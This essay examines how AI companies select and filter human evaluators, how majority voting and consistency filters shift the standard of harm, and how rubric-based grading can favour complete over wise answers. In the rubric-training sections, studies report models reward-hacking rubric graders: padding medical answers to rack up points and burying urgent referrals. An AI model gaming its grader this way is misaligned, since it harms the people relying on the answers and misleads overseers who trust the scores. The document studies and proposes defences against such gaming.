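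Annotators' traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues tested 14 traits in PluriHarms, including age, education, politics and religion, and none had a statistically significant effect. A company therefore can't use people's backgrounds to screen out inconsistent annotators or to check its filter. The filter could remove men and women, or conservatives and liberals, at equal rates and still make the pool noticeably stricter about harm.

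These results give companies a good reason to filter. Someone who scores the same greeting at 10 and 100 gives a reward model no useful information about greetings, and random labels weaken what the model learns from everyone else. In the worked example, if a fifth of the applicants clicked at random, measured support for X would fall from 67.5% to 64% and the score gap from 0.73 to 0.58. Removing those applicants would correct both figures. But the people a consistency filter removes from PluriHarms are also more permissive on average, so a company that applies the filter also changes its standard of harm, whether or not it intends to.

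The new standard may be better if inconsistent people rate requests as less harmful because they read them less carefully. The stricter average would then be closer to what everyone would say on reflection. But it may be worse, because the ratio may also penalise careful people. One annotator might score five requests about self-harm, ranging from an academic question to a demand for instructions, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another scores all five between 85 and 95. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the first gets a ratio near 1 and the second a ratio near 0, so the second counts as far more consistent, though the first may just have noticed that the requests differ. The second is also the harsher rater, so part of the 13-point gap could come from how the measure works.

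Li and colleagues, who collected the ratings, instead treat disagreement about harm as a signal of how people with different values see it. They found that traits, alone and in combination, explained about 7% of the variance in ratings. The two papers are compatible, since a person can have real values and still apply them inconsistently. A company that wants to keep the ratings that reflect values and remove the inconsistent ones has to distinguish between them within each person's labels.

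### Majority votes

Companies can also keep every evaluator in the pool and override unusual answers by majority vote. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined whom the majority represents. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each annotator agreed with the majority labels in eight labelling tasks on hate speech, sentiment and emotion.

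The majority label matched most annotators about equally well for joy. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, which is very low agreement, as did about a third of the 1,481 people who labelled sentiment. These low scores are striking because each person's own vote counted toward the majority, and most texts had only three or four votes.

Among the sentiment annotators, whose backgrounds the researchers knew, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a small but statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The spread within each racial group was about five times the gap between the two averages, so most annotators who disagreed with the majority did not do so because of their race. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some will have misunderstood the task or clicked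 carelessly.

Carelessness probably explains only a minority of disagreements about AI answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish legitimate variation in judgment from errors, which are labels chosen for invalid reasons, such as misreading the instructions. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who analyzed two public collections of preferences between AI answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error. The remaining disagreements may not all reflect firm convictions, because a preference formed on the spot is not an error by this definition.

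Majority voting does little harm where people mostly agree, but it loses minority opinions on contested items. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), a study of two collections of posts labelled for sexism, found that majority labels captured opinion well when the sexism was clear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used models with readable rules to predict how different demographic groups label content. For most groups, it found rules that flagged as unsafe material that the overall majority had called safe. The rules could only raise the predicted danger, so the method could not find groups that consider the majority overcautious.

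Voting also magnifies the effects of selection. In the worked example, a panel of five drawn at random from the whole profession would choose X 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a panel of applicants and 94% for a panel of people who had passed the value-laden gold items. If the company trained only on verdicts from panels of this last kind, the score gap would be 2.76, compared with 0.41 if it trained on individual labels from the whole profession.

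Clearer instructions can raise annotators' agreement on a factual question without removing anyone, and so can discussion. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that reaching high agreement scores requires eliminating divergent annotators or labels, but this is too strong as a general rule. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing AI-written summaries agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how hard the comparison was, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Some of them had presumably spotted a mistake and others may just have given way, but the agreement score is the same in both cases.

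### Telling carelessness from dissent

To find out whom a filter removes, researchers need data in which the careless workers have already been identified by other means. Such data is rare because most teams delete spam instead of publishing it. In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found two they could use. One was DICES, the collection of safety ratings of AI conversations. Its creators had classed 19 of 123 annotators as spammers. The other was a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their working conditions, with 40 spammers among 207 respondents.

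The team scored each person's reliability in three common ways. The first was the person's average kappa with everyone else. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the right answer and how often they answer without regard to it. The team removed the lowest scorers one by one and checked how many were spammers.

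On DICES, average kappa and MACE worked best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of annotators. In the survey, no method at any cutoff classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing an honest person subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff must have been honest. As the filters removed more people, the average answers moved away from those of the honest annotators, and opinions generally became less varied. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators with such methods, although the true share of spammers was 15% in one dataset and 19% in the other.

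The filters failed partly because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. But most of the real spammers had answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which is a quick way to finish a task. If most conversations in a set are safe, a person who always clicks "safe" will agree with the majority most of the time. A conscientious annotator who sees problems that others miss will agree less often, so an agreement filter will remove that annotator first.

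The 5% limit is a rough guide at best, because it rests on only two datasets, and the original classification of spammers may contain mistakes. Neither dataset involved experts, but the general problem should also apply to experts because it arises whenever honest people have reason to disagree.

One response is to let groups disagree. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical model that allows each group of annotators its own right answer to each item. The model treats a person's disagreement with the rest of their group as a sign of carelessness, but keeps a group's answer when the whole group differs from the majority. In tests on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, older methods lost more of the minority's answers as the groups disagreed on more items, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each annotator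 was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

The simulation suited the model because each simulated group had a single true opinion and the simulated spammers clicked at random, which real spammers mostly don't. The team also tested NUTMEG on real data from Pei and Jurgens's 2023 collection, which records annotators' demographics and their ratings of how polite emails are and how offensive online comments are. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted groups' politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. That fits Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of the same offensiveness ratings, which found no reliable demographic effects for NUTMEG to preserve.

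With expert contractors, the hard part would be identifying the groups. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health advice differed in their approach to treatment, which demographic forms don't record. Models also need many labels to learn a small group's view. In the simulation, the model needed five labels per item in total to recover the view of a group that made up 30% of annotators 92% of the time, and more than 15 for a group that made up 10%. Few companies will pay that many experts to grade the same answer.

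Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assuming that each pair of answers has one true preference. They estimate that preference from everyone's votes and score annotators by how often they match it. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable annotators agree, and a 5–0 vote can count up to twice as much as an evenly split one. The team reports better results than standard methods on alignment tests. Learning less from a 3–2 vote than from a unanimous one is sensible.

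Huang and colleagues' method judges evaluators' reliability against an underlying preference that it estimates from their votes. If group A outnumbers group B by three to one, the estimate will mostly reflect A's preferences, and members of B will look unreliable on every contested question. If a person opposes the estimate more often than not, the method even counts that person's vote for one answer as evidence for the other. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean to impose a single correct answer, but on questions of value their method comes close to doing so. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) had warned that adjusting annotators' weights to predict the majority better could marginalise minority views even more than a plain vote does.

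Other filters avoid comparing opinions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking at how long people spend on a task and adding test questions with unambiguous answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference dataset collected using such checks. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and a batch of work could not move on until annotators had passed at least 85% of them. Later, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will struggle to pass these checks, but a dissenter with a reason can pass them. However, the checks favour people who explain themselves well in writing, and someone still has to decide which explanations are poor.

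A company can also check whether annotators make the same choice when they see an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. A doctor who always prefers the blunter reply would pass, however unusual that preference is. This check is fairer than comparing annotators with their colleagues, but it still isn't neutral, because people with mild preferences are less likely to make the same choice twice. In the worked example, a member of group A would do so 68% of the time and a member of group B 58% of the time, so a strict cutoff would again remove more of group B.

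### Does filtering change the model?

Two early OpenAI projects suggest that filtering people by agreement made little difference to results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that unscreened annotators liked the finished model about as much as screened ones did. The unscreened annotators also agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6% for the screened group, a gap larger than the margins of error.

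The comparison could easily have missed a difference over contested values. In direct comparisons, annotators chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take three points. If one prompt in ten involved disputed values, and unscreened annotators chose InstructGPT 75% of the time on those and 85% on the rest, their overall figure would be 84%, well within the margin of error. The team's test of reward models on left-out annotators can't show whether unscreened annotators differ, because all of those annotators had passed the screening. A more sensitive test would ask people who had passed the screening and people who had failed it to choose between equally accurate answers that differ in caution or bluntness.

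More recent experiments have found that the choice of raters and the treatment of their disagreements can both affect a trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) trained language models on 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, combining the ratings in different ways. Keeping the disagreements reduced toxic output 53% more than majority voting did. But lower toxicity is only one aim, and it doesn't prove that the model represented the raters better. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) found that models for detecting offensive language performed worse when they learned from an unrepresentative pool, and that statistical weighting could recover some of the lost performance.

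Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, so the effect of the 13-point gap on a finished system is unknown. None of these experiments used expert contractors. A data supplier could run one that does at modest cost by paying a random sample of the doctors it rejects to label the same pairs as the doctors it keeps. It could then train one reward model on the accepted doctors' labels and another on everyone's, weighted to match the original applicants, and compare the scores to see how far the filter had moved them. Reporting results separately for dosage errors and for judgments about caution would help to distinguish the mistakes the filter removed from the dissent it removed.

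## Does grading by written criteria favour one kind of judgment?

Expert contractors often have to write down what makes an answer good, or grade answers by criteria someone else wrote. Some excellent doctors and editors may be bad at this, or dislike it enough to leave. If so, a company could lose their kind of judgment even if it keeps every label it collects.

Criterion compliance is the willingness and ability to judge by the criteria supplied and set one's own judgment aside. For example, the rubric for the feverish child gave four points for advising a visit to the doctor after three days. A compliant paediatrician who finds this advice fussy still awards the points when an answer contains it.

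Compliance is different from competence, because a doctor can apply a rubric perfectly without noticing that it contains the wrong dose. It also differs from agreement with the majority. If most graders withhold the four points because they find the advice fussy, the compliant paediatrician is in the minority, and a filter based on agreement will count against her. Nor is compliance the same as the personality trait of agreeableness, since a brusque tax lawyer may apply a rule to the letter and a kind family doctor may bend it for a patient.

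Researchers could measure how closely graders, including doctors, follow a written criterion by asking which of two answers they prefer, then giving them a criterion that favours the other one. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a project on models that score text, images, audio and video, reports a similar test on AI judges. When the stated criterion conflicted with the preference a judge had shown without it, accuracy fell by an average of 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

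### Four claims

The case against grading by written criteria combines four claims. If all four are true, a model could learn a narrower idea of good judgment than people in a profession hold, even when every contractor is skilled and honest.

| Claim | Main evidence | Status for expert contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Some good judgment resists being written down | Studies of essay readers and crowdworkers; physicians' disagreements over written criteria | Partly measured |
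| Experts differ in how readily they reduce their judgment to criteria | Everyday experience | Conjecture |
| The work attracts and keeps those who do so readily | Annotators' views of the skills they need; the tasks companies set | Conjecture, without any comparison between contractors and their colleagues |
| Models rewarded on the results learn mainly the part that experts can write down | Training experiments, mostly with AI-written rubrics | Measured on models, but not by comparing contractors' rubrics |

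### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of knowledge that is hard to write down, which he called tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Doctors also rely on judgment that is hard to write down in advance. In an invented case, a parent writes that a two-year-old has a mild fever, is drinking normally and has been "unusually good today". A reply could meet every criterion about temperature, fluids and rashes and still miss the last phrase, which would worry an experienced paediatrician because toddlers who feel well are usually harder to manage. She could now add a criterion about quiet children, but she might not have thought of it before reading the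 message, and the next worrying message will contain a different clue.

Rubrics leave out some criteria that experts could put into words but haven't. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a test of long expert writing tasks, notes that instructors often judge students' work by more than the rubric the students see. They rely partly on holistic judgment and partly on private criteria for particular assignments. A company could probably obtain such private criteria by paying experts for another hour. The extra hour would help much less with knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as what a face looks like.

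A model can also learn tacit knowledge without anyone describing it. The paediatrician who can't explain her preference can still choose the better of two answers, and a reward model can learn from thousands of such choices. Face-recognition programs learned similarly, from photographs rather than descriptions. Polanyi's idea is therefore a stronger objection to rubrics than to comparisons, and a company that collects both may lose less of this knowledge.

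Readers also apply some written criteria much less consistently than others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), people graded Korean essays by a rubric. Reliability was high for the total score (0.82, where 1 is perfect), but only 0.41 for creativity and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The AI essays led the students' by 18 points on average, and almost half of that lead came from two formal criteria on which scores were close to the maximum. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a total score can be reliable even when readers barely agree on whether the prose sounds natural.

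People may also struggle to name the features they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 crowdworkers in the PRISM dataset, who rated how important they found qualities such as safety, creativity and factual accuracy before chatting with AI models and scoring the replies. The researchers matched each quality with a measurable feature of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. On average, people who rated a quality as more important did not reliably reward the matching feature more. Length, which the survey never asked about, had the strongest link to scores. Each additional standard deviation of length went with 5.6 more points on the 100-point scale.

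These people had some insight into their own tastes. Those who gave a quality more importance tended to prefer models that other participants had found strong on it. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. It was harder to connect a quality to specific features of the text. Cautious phrases, for example, had almost no connection with how safe people found an answer. A rubric has to translate qualities into such features so that a grader has something to check. But these participants were crowdworkers, and a taste for long answers may be a bias worth removing rather than tacit wisdom.

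### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI has built two large tests on expert judgment. HealthBench relies on written criteria, while GDPval asks experts to compare whole pieces of work.

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, reports that these rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports a score of 0.681 for agreement among the physicians, slightly below the AI grader's 0.707.

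Many HealthBench criteria still require considerable judgment. A criterion like "refers the patient appropriately" leaves each grader to decide what is appropriate. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria that apply across many conversations, the majority vote classed about 70% as "normative" rather than factual or procedural. The physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with more normative language, though this explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. They agreed almost completely on clearly good answers and split much more often on borderline ones.

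GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and finance. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe in *GDPval* how OpenAI chose the people who wrote them. Candidates needed at least four years' experience and a record of professional recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those selected averaged 14 years' experience.

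For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts explained their choices in writing. They could consider style, structure and relevance without scoring each one separately. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

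GDPval's graders were therefore free to use tacit knowledge, but they had less need for it because Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involved extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, and specified the rest precisely. The researchers acknowledge that in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is. A lawyer who is unusually good at seeing that a client has asked the wrong question would have had little chance to show that skill.

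### Who takes to this kind of work?

Experts probably differ in how readily they turn judgment into criteria. Some editors can list six faults in an article, while others rewrite the opening and can say only that it now works. A supplier could measure this difference by asking experts to choose between pairs of answers and then write a rubric, and checking how often each expert's rubric gives the higher score to the answer that expert preferred. None of the studies discussed here measured this, so the size of the difference among doctors or lawyers is unknown.

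The work calls for people who can write and follow criteria. Mercor has paid people to write checklists of what makes an answer ideal, POLLUX deleted scores whose explanations broke the required format, and someone who rejects the official standard can be penalised on gold items. In a survey for Scale AI, Oxford Economics asked 914 Outlier annotators which skills mattered most in their work, allowing them to choose several.

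| Skill | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Attention to detail and accuracy | 94% |
| Following complex guidelines or instructions | 88% |
| Problem-solving or critical thinking | 74% |
| Time management | 56% |
| Subject expertise, such as medicine or law | 39% |

More than twice as many respondents chose following guidelines as chose subject expertise. This fits the idea that the job depends more on compliance than on professional knowledge, but it may also reflect who responded. Many worked mainly on language, creative writing or general projects, where a medical degree is little help, and only 3% named rubric projects as their main area. Radiologists who train medical models might put expertise first.

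The question was also about the job, not the people who do it. If surgeons said that following protocols matters in surgery, that wouldn't prove that surgery attracts unusually obedient doctors. Some annotators added in their own words that they needed to deal with ambiguous instructions and "read between the lines". That takes judgment, though perhaps mostly about what the client wants.

People may also comply because they need the money. An editor who dislikes rubrics but has rent to pay can learn to write them, and the resulting data may look just like the work of someone who enjoys it. The remedy depends on why evaluators judge by criteria. If the work attracts people who already think that way, a company can recruit others. But if the pay and the tests make everyone judge by criteria, new recruits will soon do the same, and the company will have to change the task instead.

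In Omni-Reward, written criteria affected which judgments entered the dataset. To build the project's benchmark, annotators wrote criteria for comparing two AI outputs and then, under each criterion, chose the better output or called a tie. Jin and colleagues removed 23% of the comparisons because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not agree. That left 3,725 comparisons. If both percentages refer to the original total, the team started with about 6,000 and removed nearly 1,400 because of problems with the criteria.

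It is reasonable to discard a criterion that nobody can apply, but doing so also removes any preference that its owner can describe only as "this one feels more alive", whether it reflects fine taste or a passing whim. The annotators were three computer science doctoral students who had co-written the paper, so these percentages aren't evidence about expert contractors. The samples came from a benchmark for testing reward models, not from the project's training data. But a benchmark can influence which reward models developers choose, and this one contains no preferences that failed to fit a written criterion.

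### How a complete answer beats a wise one

*Rubrics as Rewards* treats a check against a known right answer as the simplest rubric, one with a single criterion. Most rubrics for open questions add up points across many criteria, so several small successes can make up for one serious failure.

Suppose someone writes, "My baby has a fever." A short answer asks how old the baby is and says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more needs urgent medical care. A long answer gives sound general advice but never mentions age. An invented rubric might score them like this:

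| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs urgent care | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Lists danger signs in older babies | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives a paracetamol dose by weight | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommends frequent drinks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Warns against aspirin | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** | **8 (33%)** | **16 (67%)** |

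The long answer wins easily, though it could encourage the parent of a newborn to wait at home. The rubric's author recognised that age was important and gave it twice as many points as any other item. For the short answer to win, that item would have to be worth more than all the others together. The author could instead make it a requirement, so that any answer that misses it scores zero.

If a rubric gives no points or priorities, the grader has to decide how to weigh the criteria against each other. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges the exact results for 1,345 pairs of answers in which each answer was better on at least one criterion. They told the models to declare such cases undecided and not to count up criteria, but the models still picked a winner in between 9% and 81% of cases. Whenever a model picked the same answer after the researchers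 swapped the order, that answer led on more criteria. In the fever example, this habit would favour the long answer by five to one.

Models that reasoned before answering made this mistake only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a priority that the rubric's author left out. GPT-6.1-sol judged ordinary text under a rubric with no rule for settling conflicts. In about 30% of 400 cases, it picked a winner without stating the trade-off it had assumed, and so made a value judgment that no expert had written down.

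### What happens when models train on rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training can teach a model to write long answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, using the weighted sum of each rubric's criteria as the reward. They then graded it on two sets of physician-written HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" measured how much of the content required by each conversation's own rubric the answers included. "Appropriateness" used the consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

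Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model wrote answers about four times as long as before. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria for that message, including that the referral should not be buried in text.

The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and checked how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points, while removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model would therefore score higher if it replaced that advice with an extra medical term.

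Much of the damage came from adding up the points rather than from the criteria themselves. Halving the maximum length of answers barely helped. When the researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave credit only if a whole group was met, appropriateness was 34.9. When the AI judge read the whole list and gave one overall score, appropriateness was 36.7. The untrained model scored 54.1, but partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics asked for.

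Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI found a similar conflict in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a model on medical rubrics and asked a panel of three leading AI models to compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

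Using a stronger AI grader solved only part of the problem. The share of newly earned medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. The 85.8% and 78.4% figures come from the run with the stronger grader, so the conflict remained even when the grader usually applied the criteria correctly.

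Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics they analysed put too much weight on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. Criteria that checked for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were correct or that something undesirable was absent. For HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. Physicians may therefore be better than AI rubric writers at specifying what a good answer should avoid, although the two collections also cover different questions.

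Rubric training can make answers better or worse, depending on the field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two AI judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. People who believe that taste can't be itemised would have expected the writing to get worse. Professional editors might disagree with the judges, since AI models may share a preference for the kind of prose this training produces.

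Neither experiment shows an effect of selecting experts, because both trained models on rubrics from collections that AI systems had largely written. A company could test for that effect by asking two groups of doctors, one at ease with written criteria and one not, to write rubrics for the same questions. It could then train a model on each set and ask a third group of doctors to compare the models' answers without a rubric. If that group had no preference, the company could stop worrying about whether its doctors are at ease with written criteria.

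### Simple rules often beat expert intuition

Following written criteria may also improve judgment. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or the results of treatment. In nearly all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

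Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a rule that adds up the relevant factors with equal weights often beats expert judgment. In Dawes's account, experts are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. Unlike a formula, they may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

If Dawes is right, a paediatrician's overall impression may be the least reliable part of her judgment, and a rubric keeps the part she does best. An expert who refuses to judge by criteria may be defending little more than inconsistent judgment. A company that selects experts who follow criteria would then remove some noise from its ratings while losing very little wisdom.

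This is a strong reply, but the studies of prediction differ from rubric training in two ways. Researchers could check each forecast against what happened, while someone who writes a chatbot rubric rarely learns whether the parent made a good decision. Training also changes a model's answers to raise their score, whereas patients don't change their symptoms to score well on a formula. A checklist that sorts an untrained model's answers fairly well can therefore stop working once a model has been trained to satisfy it.

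Meehl also discussed cases in which an expert should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But experts tend to see too many such exceptions. In the fever example, the baby's age is a real exception, and doctors know the rule well enough to write it down. Tacit knowledge is most valuable for exceptions that nobody has thought to list.

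### Instructions can outweigh personal beliefs

Written criteria can also make it less important who does the grading. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish between descriptive labelling, in which annotators are encouraged to give their own views, and prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a given standard. In their experiment, groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets for hate speech. Agreement, corrected for chance, was low both in the group that gave its own views (0.20) and in a group that received only a short definition, but it was 0.78 in the group that followed detailed guidelines.

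Guidelines can also change how much social groups differ in their judgments. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had people from four demographic groups look for arguments in the same documents under four sets of guidelines. The size of the differences between groups depended heavily on the guidelines.

If instructions led every doctor to give the same label, the covariance in the selection formula would be zero, and it wouldn't matter which doctors the company hired. Jin and colleagues argue similarly that Omni-Reward's explicit criteria limit the effect of cultural and individual differences, and so reduce the problems caused by a lack of demographic diversity among annotators.

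People still bring their own judgment to written criteria. Pan and colleagues examined comparisons in which annotators had scored two answers on several criteria and also picked an overall winner. They looked at pairs in which one answer scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The higher-scoring answer differed from the annotator's overall choice in only 0.6% of cases when they used that annotator's own scores, but in 28.8% when they used other annotators' average scores for the same answers. Annotators' choices were consistent with their own scores, but different annotators often scored the same answers differently. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health advice also shared a rubric, and their ratings still agreed little.

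Instructions also carry their writers' biases. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 tests of language understanding and found that crowdworkers often reproduced patterns from the examples in their instructions. Wording can matter to AI judges too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a rubric alone, without the answer being judged, predicted AI judges' verdicts better than chance. This is partly because some criteria are harder to meet than others, but the researchers also point to ambiguous wording.

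Rubrics shift influence from the people who grade answers to the people who write the criteria. Each comparison a doctor makes between answers is one among thousands, but if she writes the rubric for a question, her view of when patients should visit a clinic affects the score of every answer the model tries. A company that relies on rubrics can worry less about who its graders are, but it has more reason to care who writes the criteria.

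### Anyone can read a rubric

Rubrics have one clear advantage over clicks because other people can read them. A colleague who sees four points for advising a clinic visit after three days can object to the advice or to the number of points. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such written criterion to object to. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

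AI graders also do better on narrow questions. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, cites OpenAI research in which models were better at deciding whether an answer contained an apology than at rating its overall quality. Some criteria in KWBench's own rubrics are mandatory, and the authors consider a rubric too easy if an answer that makes a mistake they expect would still meet all the mandatory criteria. In ClinConsensus, an answer must meet at least 10 of 30 criteria to get any credit, so it can't score by meeting only a few easy ones.

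Other researchers change the rubric, or how they use it, during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights criteria in response to the model's errors while trying to preserve the rubric's original purpose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random. To detect gaming, it compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's on unfamiliar kinds of questions. A judge that is always too generous would raise every score by about the same amount, so if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

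*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrites each checklist as a few broader requirements and adds conditions that cancel credit, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, both better than ordinary rubric training. The physicians' criteria that exposed the original problem were also written, so at least some of the judgment missing from the first rubrics could be put into words.

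Someone still has to notice a fault before anyone can write a criterion for it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges who compared whole answers without the rubric provided the warning. Companies could have experts make such comparisons, as OpenAI did for GDPval, and ask them to explain any preference the rubric doesn't predict. Those experts should include some who find rubrics frustrating, because they may be the most likely to see what a rubric leaves out.

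## Can the evaluators' values be seen in the finished models?

Evaluators are only one influence on a finished model. If a chatbot sends too many parents to a clinic, it may have learned this from cautious paediatricians hired as evaluators, web pages, a rule the company wrote, or another AI model that graded its answers.

### Three tests for a trace

Three tests can help tell these causes apart. First, a trait that came from the evaluators should appear or grow during post-training. If a model already sends everyone to the clinic after learning from web text, its paediatricians didn't teach it the habit. Second, the trait should match the evaluators' views better than it matches those of the public, or of the profession they are supposed to represent. To check this, researchers need to ask the evaluators the same questions they ask the model, because demographics are a poor guide to individual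 judgments. Third, the trait should change if a company changes the evaluators and nothing else.

The swap is the most convincing test, because a trait can pass the other two by coincidence. A company's staff may be young graduates, like its annotators, and may write rules that reflect their own views. The model would then change during post-training and resemble the annotators even if the annotators' labels had no effect. Post-training also includes stages without annotators. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the measure of bias for Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, rose from 46.2% to 51.5% in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

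Some traits of a finished model show that people judged its answers, but not who those people were. For example, if nearly everyone likes flattery, evaluators will teach the model to flatter however the company selects them.

### Opinion polls for language models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Some of the models were base models, trained only on text, and others had also been trained with human feedback. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

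The score is 1 when the two sets of answers match perfectly and falls as they get further apart on the answer scale. Suppose everyone in a group chooses "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that always outputs the next step, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always outputs "not at all" scores 0.

| Group | OpenAI base model (davinci) | OpenAI tuned model (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base model (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned model (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
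|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

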